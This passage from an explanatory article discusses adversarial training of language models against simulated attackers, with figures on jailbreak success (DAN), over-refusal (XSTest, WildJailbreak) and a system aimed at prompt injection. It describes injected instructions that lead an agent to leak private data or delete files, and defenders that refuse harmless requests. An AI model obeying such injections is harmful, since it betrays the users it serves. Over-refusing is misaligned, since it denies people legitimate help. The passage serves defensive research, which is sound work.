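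The simulated attacker also aims to provoke refusals of harmless requests, which is even less like what most users want. A person with a harmless question wants an answer and will usually try to make the question clear. Some real attackers, such as a competitor trying to make a company's customer service useless, might want refusals, but they are probably a small minority. For ordinary users, the XSTest figures are probably a better guide than those for WildJailbreak, whose harmless requests imitate jailbreaks. For Llama after AdvGame, the figures are 12.0% on XSTest and 30.1% on WildJailbreak.

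Real attackers also reuse jailbreaks that have worked before, because copying one takes almost no effort. On DAN, a test set of jailbreaks that people had already used, AdvGame lowered Llama's rate of harmful answers only from 49.3% to 42.0%. A simulated attacker that never rediscovers these jailbreaks gives the defender no practice against them. Bullwinkel, Kim and Minnich (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, found that their attacker's methods tended to become less varied during training. Liu and colleagues saw the same when they trained an attacker against a fixed defender. The attacker ended up using one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% with self-play.

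*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) assigns each attack a more specific aim, such as obtaining simulated private data or deleting files. The system, which OpenAI used in training GPT-5.6, mainly targets *prompt injection*, where an outsider plants instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. The attacker earns a reward for achieving its aim, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. The rewards are not exact opposites, because a defender that abandons its task can stop the attacker without earning its own full reward.

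The simulated attacker gets no reward for an attack that changes something a real outsider couldn't control. This makes its moves more realistic, and its assigned aims resemble those of real thieves and saboteurs. But a reward for obtaining private data doesn't reflect what the data are worth. A developer could multiply the attacker's reward by an estimate of that value and subtract the cost of the attack, as Kireev and colleagues did when setting budgets for card fraud. This would be as hard for a chat model as for an image classifier, but easier for an agent that makes payments, because the developer knows how much money each transaction puts at risk.
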